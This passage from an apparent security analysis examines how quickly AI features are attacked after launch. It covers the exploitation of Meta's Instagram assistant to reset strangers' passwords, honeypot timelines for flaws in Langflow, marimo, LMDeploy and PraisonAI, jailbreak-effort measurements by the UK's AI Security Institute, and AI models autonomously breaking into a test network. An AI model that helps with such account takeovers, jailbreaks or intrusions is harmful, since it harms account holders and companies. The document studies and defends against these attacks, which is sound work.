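But Meta's defence depends on a narrow meaning of "tool". The model, the code it calls and the check on the address are all parts of one feature, which let criminals take over people's accounts. The missing access controls that Westnedge described are also largely the same thing as Meta's failed check. Meta and its critics mainly disagree about what Meta should do next. If the bug was the whole problem, Meta can fix it and restore the assistant's old powers. The critics would also limit those powers, because otherwise the next missing check could do as much harm.

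The critics are right that a strict address check turns away people who have lost both their email account and their Instagram password, and who may need help the most. To help them, Meta has to link a new address, which requires better proof of identity than a chat and a plausible location. Meta already had one possible form of proof, an optional selfie video that it added to account recovery in 2025.

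Giving the job back to people might not solve the problem. The Next Web argues that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity, but it also notes that username thieves used to bribe phone company employees. But people work more slowly, and someone on a support team might have questioned why so many customers suddenly had new email addresses.

Automation helps users, since Instagram was notorious for offering almost no human help. Meta told Isaac and Tan that its automated agents had increased the number of people who recovered hacked accounts in the US and Canada by 30% in 2025. That figure is weak evidence about this assistant, because Meta had already published a similar one in December, when it was only starting to test the assistant on Facebook.

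### The test that would have found the flaw

Given Meta's explanation, the appropriate test is an authorisation test, which checks whether a system refuses a request from someone with no right to make it. The tester needs one Instagram account and two mailboxes, only one of which is linked to the account. While logged out, the tester asks the assistant to reset the account's password and supplies the address of the unlinked mailbox. The system passes if nothing arrives in that mailbox and the account's password and email address stay the same.

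The tester should check the mailbox and the account rather than rely on the assistant's reply, because a model can write a refusal after the software has already sent the link. They should then repeat the request through a VPN and from every screen that leads to the assistant. They should also send it directly to the server, a test that would have shown whether Meta had only removed a button. Finally, they should make a request with the correct mailbox to confirm that the real owner can still get in.

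None of this takes any skill in manipulating language models, and one person could probably do it in an afternoon. The company needs to run the test again whenever the recovery code changes. If Meta's engineers introduced the bug on 17 April, the assistant could have passed on launch day and failed a month later.

A test for jailbreaks could easily have missed the problem, since the model may not have broken any of its rules. A tester reading the conversation would have seen a customer ask for help and receive it, and could have spotted the mistake only by knowing which address belonged to the account.

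The critics' view calls for a broader exercise before anyone writes a test, because an authorisation test can show that a check works but not that it is strong enough for the action it protects. The company lists every action the assistant can take and, as David C advises, assumes the worst about each by asking what a stranger could do with it. For password resets by Meta's assistant, this would have shown that a stranger could take any account without two-factor authentication. The company can then decide whether the assistant should be able to reset passwords at all, and whether some actions need a delay, a message to the old address or an employee's approval.

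### How typical is this case?

There are few confirmed cases to compare with Meta's. Reuters mentions a Chevrolet dealership whose chatbot a user tricked into selling a Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1, but gives no date for the trick or the chatbot's launch. Reuters also doesn't report that the dealership handed over a car, and without a victim, the trick was closer to a demonstration than a crime.

In early 2026 attackers also published malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers. These add-ons targeted real users, so they are a better match for the Meta case. But an add-on's publication date doesn't show when the first victim installed it, which may be an hour or a month later. Download counts don't show this either, since they can include researchers and automated scanners. Of the three cases, only Meta's has official dates for both the exploitation and its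 discovery.

Those dates are on record because the attack exposed personal information, and Maine's form for reporting such breaches asks for the date of the breach and the date the company found it. If criminals get a shop's AI assistant to issue false refunds, the shop may lose a lot of money without exposing anyone's data, and it may never tell the public. Official records will therefore tend to miss attacks that only cost the company money.

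Meta's assistant was also an unusually attractive target. It could give criminals access to accounts on one of the world's largest social networks, and they could easily sell the accounts they stole. Few new AI features offer criminals so much for one short message, so most may take longer than 29 days to be attacked. But the attacks on Meta's assistant may have begun sooner than that, if the people on Telegram were already using the method in March.

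The flaw itself is much less unusual. Any company that lets an assistant change customers' accounts has to check who is asking, and more companies are about to face that problem. In the same week it reported the breach, Meta introduced an agent that lets other businesses automate bookings and transactions for their customers.

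## How fast are flaws in the software behind AI features attacked once published?

In spring 2026, the security company Sysdig ran decoy servers with newly published flaws in three open-source AI tools, and attackers exploited the flaws within about 10 to 20 hours of publication. Press reports also described an attack on a fourth flaw in less than four hours, but that was the time until a scan. All these times are counted from a flaw's publication, so they apply to both old and new AI features.

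### What AI features run on

The flaw in Meta's assistant was in Meta's own code. Many companies write much less of the code behind their AI features and rely on open-source tools. Langflow, for example, is a workflow builder in which staff make a chatbot or agent by connecting boxes on a screen. Data scientists write and run code in marimo, a notebook that opens in a web browser. LMDeploy is a model server, which runs a language model on a company's own machines and passes its output to other programs. PraisonAI coordinates several agents working on one task.

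Attackers target these tools mainly for the passwords and keys on their servers. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026), Langflow servers hold keys to AI providers, databases and cloud accounts. A thief can use a cloud key to copy a company's data or run programs at its expense. In the Microsoft article *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) describe attackers who stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency on exposed AI systems.

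Sysdig adds that data science teams often set up such tools outside normal security review. It gives no figures, but the explanation is plausible because an analyst can install a notebook in minutes to try out an idea. The security team may still not know the notebook exists by the time it holds the password to a customer database.

Some of these tools also have to accept requests from strangers. The researcher who found the Langflow flaw writes on HackerNoon that companies share Langflow chatbots through links that work without a login.

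### Langflow: a scan at 20 hours, a theft at 25

GitHub, the website that hosts the code of all four projects, listed the Langflow advisory at 20:05 UTC on 17 March. Within hours, Sysdig put vulnerable copies of Langflow online as honeypots across several cloud providers. The flaw was in the part of Langflow that runs public chatbots. It let a visitor replace the chatbot's workflow with their own, and the server ran any code in the new workflow.

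At 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the listing, an automated scanner made a decoy run a harmless command and report the result. Four internet addresses sent identical code, and Sysdig thinks one person used all four. Over the next few hours, an attacker with custom scripts searched for password files and tried to install a second program from a server prepared in advance. The first theft of passwords and keys came at 20:55, just under 25 hours after the listing. Sysdig counted six addresses in 48 hours, but they may have belonged to only two attackers, because data from the last two went to the same server.

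Some of these visitors could have been researchers. In SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026), Michael Clark, who directs Sysdig's threat research, responded to this possibility by saying that researchers do not typically download additional programs onto a server they are testing. This is good evidence that the later visitors were not researchers, but it doesn't apply to the scans behind the 20-hour figure, because a researcher counting vulnerable servers might have run the same harmless command. The 25-hour figure is therefore better evidence of how quickly criminals acted.

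### Marimo, hour by hour

Marimo includes a terminal, where users type commands for the computer to run. Unlike other parts of the program, the terminal did not check that a visitor had logged in, so anyone who could reach it over the internet could control the server with the same privileges as marimo.

GitHub listed the advisory at 21:50 UTC on 8 April, and Sysdig again set up decoys within hours. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes four visits from one address in India, which may have been a relay for someone elsewhere.

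The first visit began at 07:31 on 9 April, 9 hours and 41 minutes after the listing. The attacker ran a short script to confirm that the flaw worked and left after nine seconds. Two minutes later they came back and typed commands by hand, moving between folders and apparently mistyping one command. They returned at 07:43 and by 07:44 had opened a settings file that contained fake cloud keys. They then tried to read every other file in the folder, looked for keys to other servers, and logged out at 07:45. At 08:57 they returned, read the settings file again and checked the list of past commands, probably to see whether another attacker had been there.

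Sysdig's figure of under three minutes for the theft covers only the attacker's third visit. The theft came 13 minutes after the attacker first connected, which is still too little time for most companies to notice and respond.

The 9-hour figure also depends on a single attacker. In the first 12 hours, 125 other addresses only scanned for open ports and web pages, and some of them might have scanned any new server, whatever software it ran.

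More attackers soon followed. Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-39987 update*, reports 662 exploitation events between 11 and 14 April from 11 addresses, although the article's timeline gives 12. One attacker installed malware, and others used passwords from the marimo decoys to enter decoy databases. Sysdig had added decoys by then, which may explain some of the increase. A single address also accounted for 195 of the events.

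### LMDeploy and PraisonAI

LMDeploy can serve models that read images. A request can include an image's web address, which the server then fetches. Vulnerable versions did not check whether that address was on the company's internal network, so a stranger could use the server to contact machines they could not reach directly.

Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) dates the first attempt to exploit the flaw to 03:35 UTC on 22 April, 12 hours and 31 minutes after it appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to reach the cloud credential service, two kinds of database and several other internal addresses. Sysdig reports no theft. The attacker also switched between two models, which Sysdig thinks was a precaution in case one refused the request. The flaw was in the code that fetched images, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have fixed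 it.

PraisonAI came with an old server program whose login check was turned off. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) reports that 3 hours and 44 minutes passed between GitHub's listing of the flaw on 11 May and a visit by a program that identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0". The program requested the list of agents without logging in, which was enough to confirm the flaw, but it never sent the request that would have started the agents.

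Clark describes the visit as consistent with a validation step, in which a scanner records a vulnerable server and moves on. Yet the same article presents the case as an example of rapid exploitation, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Targeted PraisonAI Vulnerability Hours After Disclosure* reported "exploitation attempts". CISA does not count scanning as exploitation, so this case would not qualify under its rule. Somebody may have returned later with other tools, but Clark reports no such attack. The figure measures how soon somebody started looking for vulnerable servers.

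### When did the clock start?

Sysdig measures the time to attack from when an advisory appears in GitHub's main list. LMDeploy's developers had already published a notice in their own repository on 18 April, about 84 hours before the first attack. The US National Vulnerability Database had a record of the flaw about 30 hours before the attack.

Sysdig explains in a footnote that it used the main list because notices in individual repositories are hard to search, so a reader has to follow each project separately. This is a fair reason when measuring attackers who watch for any new flaw. A company that runs LMDeploy, however, knows which project to follow, and one that followed it had three and a half days to respond instead of half a day.

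The later start date is harder to defend for PraisonAI. OSV's *CVE-2026-44338* (2026) shows that the flaw appeared in CVE, the standard public list of known flaws, on 8 May, about 76 hours before the scan. Snyk's *Missing Authentication for Critical Function Affecting praisonai package* (2026) also dates the disclosure to 8 May. Clark's timeline begins on 11 May and does not mention the earlier record.

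The Langflow project published its notice on 16 March. Counting from that notice, the time to attack was about two days rather than 20 hours. GitHub's listing time for the marimo flaw is the same as the time it reviewed the advisory, so the project may have published its own notice earlier.

| Software | Sysdig's figure | From an earlier public notice | What the visitors did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow | About 20 hours | About 2 days | Ran a harmless command, with thefts from about 25 hours |
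| marimo | 9 hours 41 minutes | Not established | Stole fake credentials |
| LMDeploy | 12 hours 31 minutes | About 84 hours | Searched the internal network |
| PraisonAI | 3 hours 44 minutes | About 76 hours | Scanned for the flaw |

The end of each interval is uncertain too, but here the error makes attackers look slower, because real servers may have been attacked hours before the decoys were. Sysdig set up the Langflow, marimo and LMDeploy decoys after the advisories appeared, so the decoys could not record earlier attacks. The first attacker to find a decoy had also probably tried other servers first.

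Sysdig's choice of cases matters more than either error. Sysdig does not say how many advisories it set up decoys for without seeing an attack. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026), which uses reports from real servers, found that 36% of 332 exploited flaws were attacked within a day of publication. Attacks as fast as those Sysdig recorded are therefore common, but most of the flaws CrowdSec counted were first attacked later, and the count leaves out flaws that nobody exploited.

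Sysdig also sells intrusion detection software, which its articles recommend. But it published the attackers' addresses and the times of their visits, which other companies can compare with their own logs. Sekoia, another security company, had a similar experience with a decoy of Flowise, a tool much like Langflow. An attacker stole the decoy's credentials and tried to misuse its AI agent.

CISA added the Langflow flaw to its catalogue on 25 March (NIST, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026) and the marimo flaw on 23 April (GCVE, *CVE-2026-39987*, 2026). These entries may not independently confirm the attacks, because CISA accepts attacks on honeypots as evidence and could have relied on data from Sysdig's honeypots.

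### How an advisory becomes an attack

Users need an advisory to learn whether they are affected and what to do, but attackers can read it too. The marimo advisory, GitHub's *GHSA-2679-6MX9-H9XC* (2026), names the terminal as the faulty part, explains which check is missing and describes how to set up a vulnerable copy for testing. An attacker can practise on that copy until the attack works, then write a script that tries it on servers across the internet. The visitor who spent nine seconds on Sysdig's decoy was evidently using such a script. A missing login check is among the easiest flaws to exploit, because the attacker only has to connect.

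If an advisory gives few details, an attacker can often learn the rest from the fix. Open-source projects publish their code, so anyone can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Langflow's developers added a fix to their public code on 10 March, six days before they published the advisory. The researcher who reported the flaw had found it in a similar way, by studying Langflow's fix for an earlier flaw and looking for the same mistake elsewhere in the program.

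Sysdig is misleading about Langflow when it stresses that no proof of concept, meaning code that demonstrates an attack, was public when Langflow, marimo and LMDeploy were first attacked. The 17 March version of GitHub's advisory, *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow via Public Flow Build Endpoint* (2026), already contained a tested proof of concept. The scanner that arrived the next day followed the same steps in the same order, creating a workflow and then sending code to it, so its author may have adapted the published example instead of working from a description. The marimo advisory also contains a proof of concept, but GitHub last updated that text about 12 hours after the first attack, so the example may not have been there when the attack began.

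Keeping flaws secret would also put users at risk. Langflow's developers at first closed the report without publishing it. The researcher persuaded them to reopen it, arguing on HackerNoon that users would otherwise receive no automatic alerts. He was right to insist, because the repaired code was already public and attackers could study it while users had no reason to update. Projects could hold back the working example for a few days, although this would gain little time with a flaw as simple as marimo's.

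### Did the attackers use AI?

Sysdig saw somebody exploit the marimo flaw within ten hours and inferred that attackers use AI to read advisories and write exploits. It argues similarly in its article on LMDeploy that an advisory this detailed is practically a ready-made prompt for a language model. Models can certainly write exploits this simple, but a honeypot records only the traffic it receives, which doesn't reveal whether a person or a model wrote the code.

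The speed of the attack doesn't show whether the attacker used AI either, because a competent person could have written the marimo script in well under an hour. If the attacker was in India, the advisory came out at 3:20 a.m. local time and the attack began at 1 p.m., so the attacker could have slept in between and still had time to write the script. Sysdig could closely observe only the attacker's exploration of the server. It judged from the timing and the steps taken that this was done manually, which suggests that the attacker didn't use AI for that part.

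The evidence of AI use is stronger for an attack on 10 May, in which an intruder got in through the same marimo flaw and then copied an internal database. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, attributes the later stages to an AI agent. The commands included a note in Chinese that meant "See what else we can do", were formatted so that another program could easily read the results, and came from six addresses in quick succession. Clark calls this the first intrusion driven by an AI agent that Sysdig had captured, so by Sysdig's account the April attacks were not driven by one. The May attack also came a month after the advisory, so it is not evidence of how quickly AI can turn an advisory into an attack.

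An attack's speed alone is poor evidence that the attacker used AI. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a human who exploited the marimo flaw reached a gateway to other servers in eight seconds. Attackers' own records are more convincing. By November, *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) could use an operator's leaked logs to describe an attack run with AI agents.

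### What this means for a launch

If a company launches a feature on a vulnerable version after the advisory is published, the feature is exposed from the first hour rather than a few hours later, because attackers already have working tools and are looking for servers to use them on.

Obscurity protects software less from attackers than from researchers, who tend to pick well-known products. About 145,000 GitHub users had bookmarked Langflow, compared with about 20,000 for marimo and fewer than 8,000 for LMDeploy, yet attackers hit the two smaller projects sooner. These three cases, which Sysdig chose, show that an obscure tool can be attacked within a day, but they cannot establish a rule.

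Installing the latest version before launch may not be enough. Suppose Larkfield had launched a Langflow chatbot on 27 March with version 1.8.2, the newest official release. Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, a report by the security company JFrog, ran the published attack against that version and found that it still worked, although the release notes and public databases listed the flaw as fixed. According to Penligent, the first official release with a working fix came out on 14 April, four weeks after GitHub listed the flaw.

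Faster patching could not have protected Larkfield during those weeks. It could have used a test build that JFrog had found to contain a working fix, blocked outside access to the faulty function, or postponed the launch. To discover the problem, its engineers would have had to run the published attack against their own copy.

Lists of affected versions can also be wrong. The text of the marimo advisory lists versions up to 0.20.4 as affected, but marimo's own notice extends the range to 0.22.5. A company running version 0.22 could have read only the advisory and concluded that it was safe.

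Entries in official databases may appear too late for a launch-day check. The National Vulnerability Database published its marimo record about 11 hours after the first attack, and GitHub's Langflow record, *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), is dated 20 March, two days after the first scans. CISA took a week to add Langflow and two weeks to add marimo. Before launch, a company therefore needs a list of the components it uses and should check each project's own notices as well as the databases.

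The company should also find out which of those components a stranger can reach. All four visits began with a connection from the public internet, so a notebook or model server that only staff can reach would not have been exposed to them. A public chatbot has to stay reachable, but the company can limit which keys it stores on the server. If Larkfield's chatbot only looks up deliveries, a key that can only read delivery records would give a thief far less access than one that opens the company's whole cloud account.

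## Is the interval really shrinking, and what is driving it?

For software in general, attackers probably exploit flaws sooner after they are made public than they did in 2018, but the most quoted figures exaggerate the change. Much of the recorded drop in that time also came before AI models could help attackers much. None of the main figures covers the time from an AI feature's launch to the first crime against it. Some AI models have become harder to jailbreak, and experts have needed hours instead of minutes to get past their safety rules.

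### What the main figures measure

Mandiant measures the mean time from the release of a patch to exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives it as 63 days for 2018, minus 1 for 2024 and an estimated minus 7 for 2025. The averages are negative because of zero-days, flaws that attackers use before a patch exists.

The security company Rapid7 (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to its appearance in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. The median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 days in 2025. Rapid7 also counted 146 newly published severe flaws with confirmed exploitation that year, up from 71 the year before.

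The website Zero Day Clock charts the time from a flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database to the first recorded sign of exploitation. Its *Methodology* gives a median of 771 days for flaws from 2018, 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. According to Resilient Cyber, the site's creator is Sergej Epp, security chief of Sysdig, which ran the decoy servers that attackers hit within hours of an advisory.

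| Series | Clock starts | Clock stops | Type of average | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Patch released | Exploitation | Mean | 63 days (2018), −1 (2024), −7 (2025) |
| Rapid7 | Flaw published | CISA lists the flaw | Median | 8.5 days (2024), 5.0 (2025) |
| Zero Day Clock | Flaw enters the US database | Earliest date in the site's sources | Median | 771 days (2018), 0.5 (2024), 0 (2025) |

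All three series leave out flaws with no known exploitation, which are the great majority. Zero Day Clock has confirmed exploitation for only about 1.5% of published flaws. A median of five days therefore describes only the small group of flaws that attackers were caught exploiting, and doesn't mean that a typical flaw is attacked within a week.

### How an average can fall below zero

Suppose attackers exploit four flaws, three of them 1, 2 and 3 days after the patch and the fourth 34 days before its patch. The mean is (1 + 2 + 3 − 34) ÷ 4, or minus 7 days, the same as Mandiant's figure for 2025. The median is 1.5 days, halfway between the two middle values, 1 and 2. A company that installed every patch on the day of release would have avoided three of the four attacks.

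Kutscher takes Mandiant's figure to mean that exploitation before a patch is now routine. But the figure is a mean, and a mean can't show this by itself because a few very early attacks can outweigh many later ones. Dumitraș, a security researcher, used data from 11 million computers to study 18 zero-day attacks and found that they lasted a median of eight months. If attackers exploited one flaw that long (240 days) before its patch and thirty others a day after theirs, the mean would still be about minus 7 days.

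Mandiant has better evidence that zero-days matter. The three flaws it saw exploited most often in 2025, in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, were all zero-days. But this pattern isn't new. Most of the exploited flaws in an older Mandiant analysis on Google Cloud's website were also zero-days, and attackers had used two flaws from 2018 within hours of a patch.

A change in the mix of attackers could also lower the mean, even if no attacker worked any faster. Espionage groups often use zero-days, and Help Net Security reports that they made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, double their share in 2024.

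Patching quickly remains useful whatever the mean interval is. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found that even hackers linked to foreign states often used flaws that victims could already have patched.

### Why one series gives 63 days for 2018 and another 771

The difference between a mean and a median doesn't explain this gap. Zero Day Clock's mean for 2018 is 830 days, even further from Mandiant's 63. The two series also measure from different events and count different flaws, but the biggest problem is probably how Zero Day Clock dates an attack.

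For many flaws, Zero Day Clock uses the date on which CISA or VulnCheck, a security company, added the flaw to a list. CISA only started its list in November 2021, so if attackers exploited a flaw the day after its publication in June 2018, the earliest date the list could give would be more than three years later. The site tries to correct for this by taking earlier dates from a VulnCheck database of exploit code, but the date when somebody published code isn't the date of an attack either.

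Rapid7's series has the same weakness on a smaller scale. CISA took a week or two to list the Langflow and marimo flaws, which attackers had tried to exploit on Sysdig's decoys within about a day. If CISA listed flaws three or four days sooner, Rapid7's median would fall by about as much as it did in 2025, even if attackers behaved no differently.

In the blog post *Zero Day Clock*, Jericho (2026) argues that the chart on the site of that name mostly reflects skewed data. Jericho works on VulnDB, a paid database of flaws that competes with the site's sources, but the specific criticisms are easy to check. The site has given two definitions of its measure, one ending at confirmed exploitation and the other when a working exploit becomes available. A page about the project on the site also uses the "first working exploit" as the endpoint.

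The start date can be wrong too. If a project announces a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Tuesday and the US database adds it on Wednesday, Zero Day Clock would record a zero-day. This may help explain why Jericho found 320 zero-days for 2024 on the site but only 89 in VulnDB. Jericho also dates the start of CISA's list almost a year too late, but the argument doesn't depend on that date.

Even if every date were correct, another bias would remain. Attackers have had eight years to exploit flaws from 2018, but only a few months to exploit those from 2026. Suppose attackers always exploit four of the flaws published each January, 1, 30, 300 and 900 days after publication. Somebody counting in May 2026 would find all four for 2018, with a median of 165 days, but only the first two for 2026, with a median of 15.5 days. The interval would appear to have shrunk by 90%, although attackers had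 not become any faster.

Zero Day Clock's 2026 figure comes from an audit in May and covers only 44 flaws. The audit confirmed that the site's calculations follow its own rules, but that does not show that a listing date is a good substitute for an attack date. Jericho is right to doubt the site's projection of a one-minute average by 2028.

The evidence that the interval is shrinking is stronger than the evidence for how much. Mandiant measures the time to the exploitation itself rather than to a listing, and its figure fell by 64 days between 2018 and 2024. A shift towards zero-days may explain some of that drop, but a company that used to have weeks to install an important patch should not expect to have them now.

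### The missing figure for AI features

None of these three series measures how soon after launch AI features are exploited. They cover all kinds of software, and they omit flaws with no public record, like the one in Larkfield's assistant.

The Meta case gives a launch-to-exploitation time of 29 days, but one case can't show a trend. Adding cases from AI incident databases would be of limited help, because these databases record only things that went wrong and so leave out features nobody attacked. They would also share Zero Day Clock's bias, since a feature launched last month can appear only if someone attacked it within a month. Someone would also have to remove demonstrations recorded as attacks, such as the OECD's entry on Antigravity.

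There is no good evidence yet that criminals attack new AI features sooner than they did a few years ago. They may well do so, but the figures people usually cite as proof measure something else.

### Jailbreaks that take longer to develop

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how much work it takes to break a model's safety rules. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first, using an attack that was already public. The second took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

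Both tests were about biological misuse, which AI companies defend more heavily than most subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful ones. The time also varied between companies, from about half an hour to five hours for their latest models. Davies calls this time a "pretty rough metric". AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

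The improvement came mainly from companies' investment in defences, such as separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. More capable models were not much safer by default. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. A company that switches to a newer model therefore can't assume the new one will resist attacks better.

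In 2026, AISI continued to break the models it tested. According to The Decoder, AISI researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its defences, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Penligent reports that AISI also found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of tests before GPT-5.6 launched, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

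The research organisation FAR.AI had less success with the same generation of models. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four models reliably, and the cost varied more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's results, because OpenAI had fixed the attacks AISI found before launch and the two groups may have used different methods.

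OpenAI reports more progress since then. On its own set of jailbreak tests for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI was testing its own product, and a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence of how well a model would resist someone who keeps inventing new ones. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated method of generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. As such tools spread, hours of expert work will become a less useful measure of how hard a model is to break.

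The jailbreak results show that protection can improve quickly when companies pay for it, but not that AI features as a whole have become safer. A filter that catches questions about dangerous viruses would not block an email containing instructions for Larkfield's assistant to change a delivery address.

### Does AI explain the faster attacks?

The timing is evidence against AI being the main cause of the fall up to 2024. AISI found that the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level hacking tasks, and it did not test a model that could complete any expert-level task until 2025. By then Mandiant's average had dropped from 63 days to minus 1, and Zero Day Clock's median had fallen from 771 days to less than one. Kutscher also writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI.

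Writing an exploit once took considerable time. A study of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016 by RAND, a research organisation, found that the median time to develop a working exploit was 22 days, Federal Times reports. But those flaws were not public, so the developers had no advisory or patch to study. People with that help could work much faster, as the 2018 attacks that came within hours show.

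AI is a more plausible cause of changes from 2026 onwards. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which the model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra also found and exploited two zero-days during OpenAI's testing.

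These tests show what a model can do for a skilled company with full access to it. Evidence about real attackers is thinner, and it changed in autumn 2026. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. A similar observation about exploitation accompanied the NCSC's annual report at the start of November. Three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

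The statements are compatible. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) is part of an annual review covering the year to the end of August, just before the rise began. Attackers may also have used AI for intrusions they would otherwise have done by hand, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks more than the total. The NCSC's announcement doesn't settle this, because it uses the word "marked" instead of giving a figure.

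The agency reported that attackers were using software designed for red teaming, together with cheap open AI models or access bought from illegal resellers. These tools changed the speed, scale, persistence and cost of attacks, but the attackers still exploited familiar weaknesses and gained no ability that a typical attacker lacked.

AI may also speed up attacks indirectly, by helping defenders find flaws. The developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month in autumn 2026. Attackers can learn about flaws from published fixes, so they will have more recent flaws to choose from if companies can't install patches as fast as AI helps developers write them.

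### What an AI-run attack costs

AISI's most striking evidence about attackers' costs comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026. It describes a test in which AI models had to break into a simulated company network, called Zero Energy, without human help. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no weak route left by the designers for the models to find, and it had stronger security controls.

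GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that a successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost a median of $168 and took a median of 15.4 hours. The medians for GPT-6 Astra were $429 and 42.6 hours. The headline's figure of about five hours comes from the single fastest run, which cost an estimated $50.

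Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. The network had automated defences but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. It was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, so although they had no passwords, they in effect began with a foothold inside the network.

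The test therefore measured the cost of moving from a foothold to control of a network that had automated defences but no staff watching it. It didn't measure the cost of getting in from outside, or of doing so unnoticed, which AISI plans to test separately. The models worked without internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do.

The useful comparison for the five hours the model took to break AISI's network would be the time a team of human attackers needs to break the same network. Some coverage instead used the five months AISI spent building it, which, as Thesis9 points out, compares building a test with passing it.

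The $168 also leaves out the cost of obtaining a model without safeguards. OpenAI restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users, so a criminal would have to jailbreak the public version or deceive OpenAI's vetting. If a jailbreak cost $14,000, FAR.AI's lower limit for two earlier models, it would cost far more than one attack, but if the attacker used it a hundred times before OpenAI noticed, it would add only $140 to each attack.

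Open models give attackers another route, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI cautions that these results don't predict whether open models will match the larger jumps closed models made afterward. If they do, the safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra will have given defenders only months of extra time.

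Lower attack costs matter most to companies that relied on being too small to be worth attacking. A skilled person who charges for days of work has to choose targets carefully, but a criminal who can run a model overnight for a few hundred dollars could try Larkfield as well and lose little if the attempt fails. The test makes that low price plausible, though it doesn't show that such an attempt would succeed against a real shop.

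### Attention, faster releases and more powerful features

Attackers and security companies both watch advisories more closely now, which probably explains part of the change. Sysdig's decoys recorded some attackers scanning for a new flaw within hours. More security companies run decoys and keep lists of exploited flaws than in 2018. An attack that once would have gone unnoticed for a year may now be detected and dated within a day, which shortens the recorded interval even if the attacker is no faster. None of the three series separates faster attacks from faster detection.

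Criminals have also divided up the work, with one group breaking in and another stealing the data or demanding a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group often installs the second group's malware itself. Reporters can easily confuse this figure with the time to exploit a flaw. A faster hand-off gives victims less time to respond after a break-in, but doesn't make the break-in happen sooner. The median time before victims discovered an intruder rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025.

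Faster releases are a reasonable explanation for the greater number of flaws in AI features. Rapid7 warns that companies are adopting AI quickly and leaving gaps in how they govern it, and that model servers and related tools have familiar weaknesses, such as poor login checks. It gives no figures for how release speed affects attacks. A rushed launch could shorten the time from launch to exploitation, because more mistakes would be present on the first day. It is less clear why it would shorten the time from an advisory to an attack, since the flaw is public by then however carefully the company worked.

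What new features can do may matter more than how quickly they are released. AISI finds that people increasingly trust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. An assistant that only answers questions gives a thief little to sell, but one that can move money or reset a password is worth attacking as soon as it launches. Meta's assistant fits this explanation, though it is only one case. A company planning a launch can act on this cause more easily than on the others, because it decides what its feature can do.

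## Which features and which flaws should be tested first?

A company that can't test everything before launch should start with the features that would let a stranger do the most damage. Within each feature, it should first test the checks that limit what the model's output can trigger. Whether testing can wait until after launch depends on how soon attacks are likely to start.

### Why a shorter interval favours testing before launch

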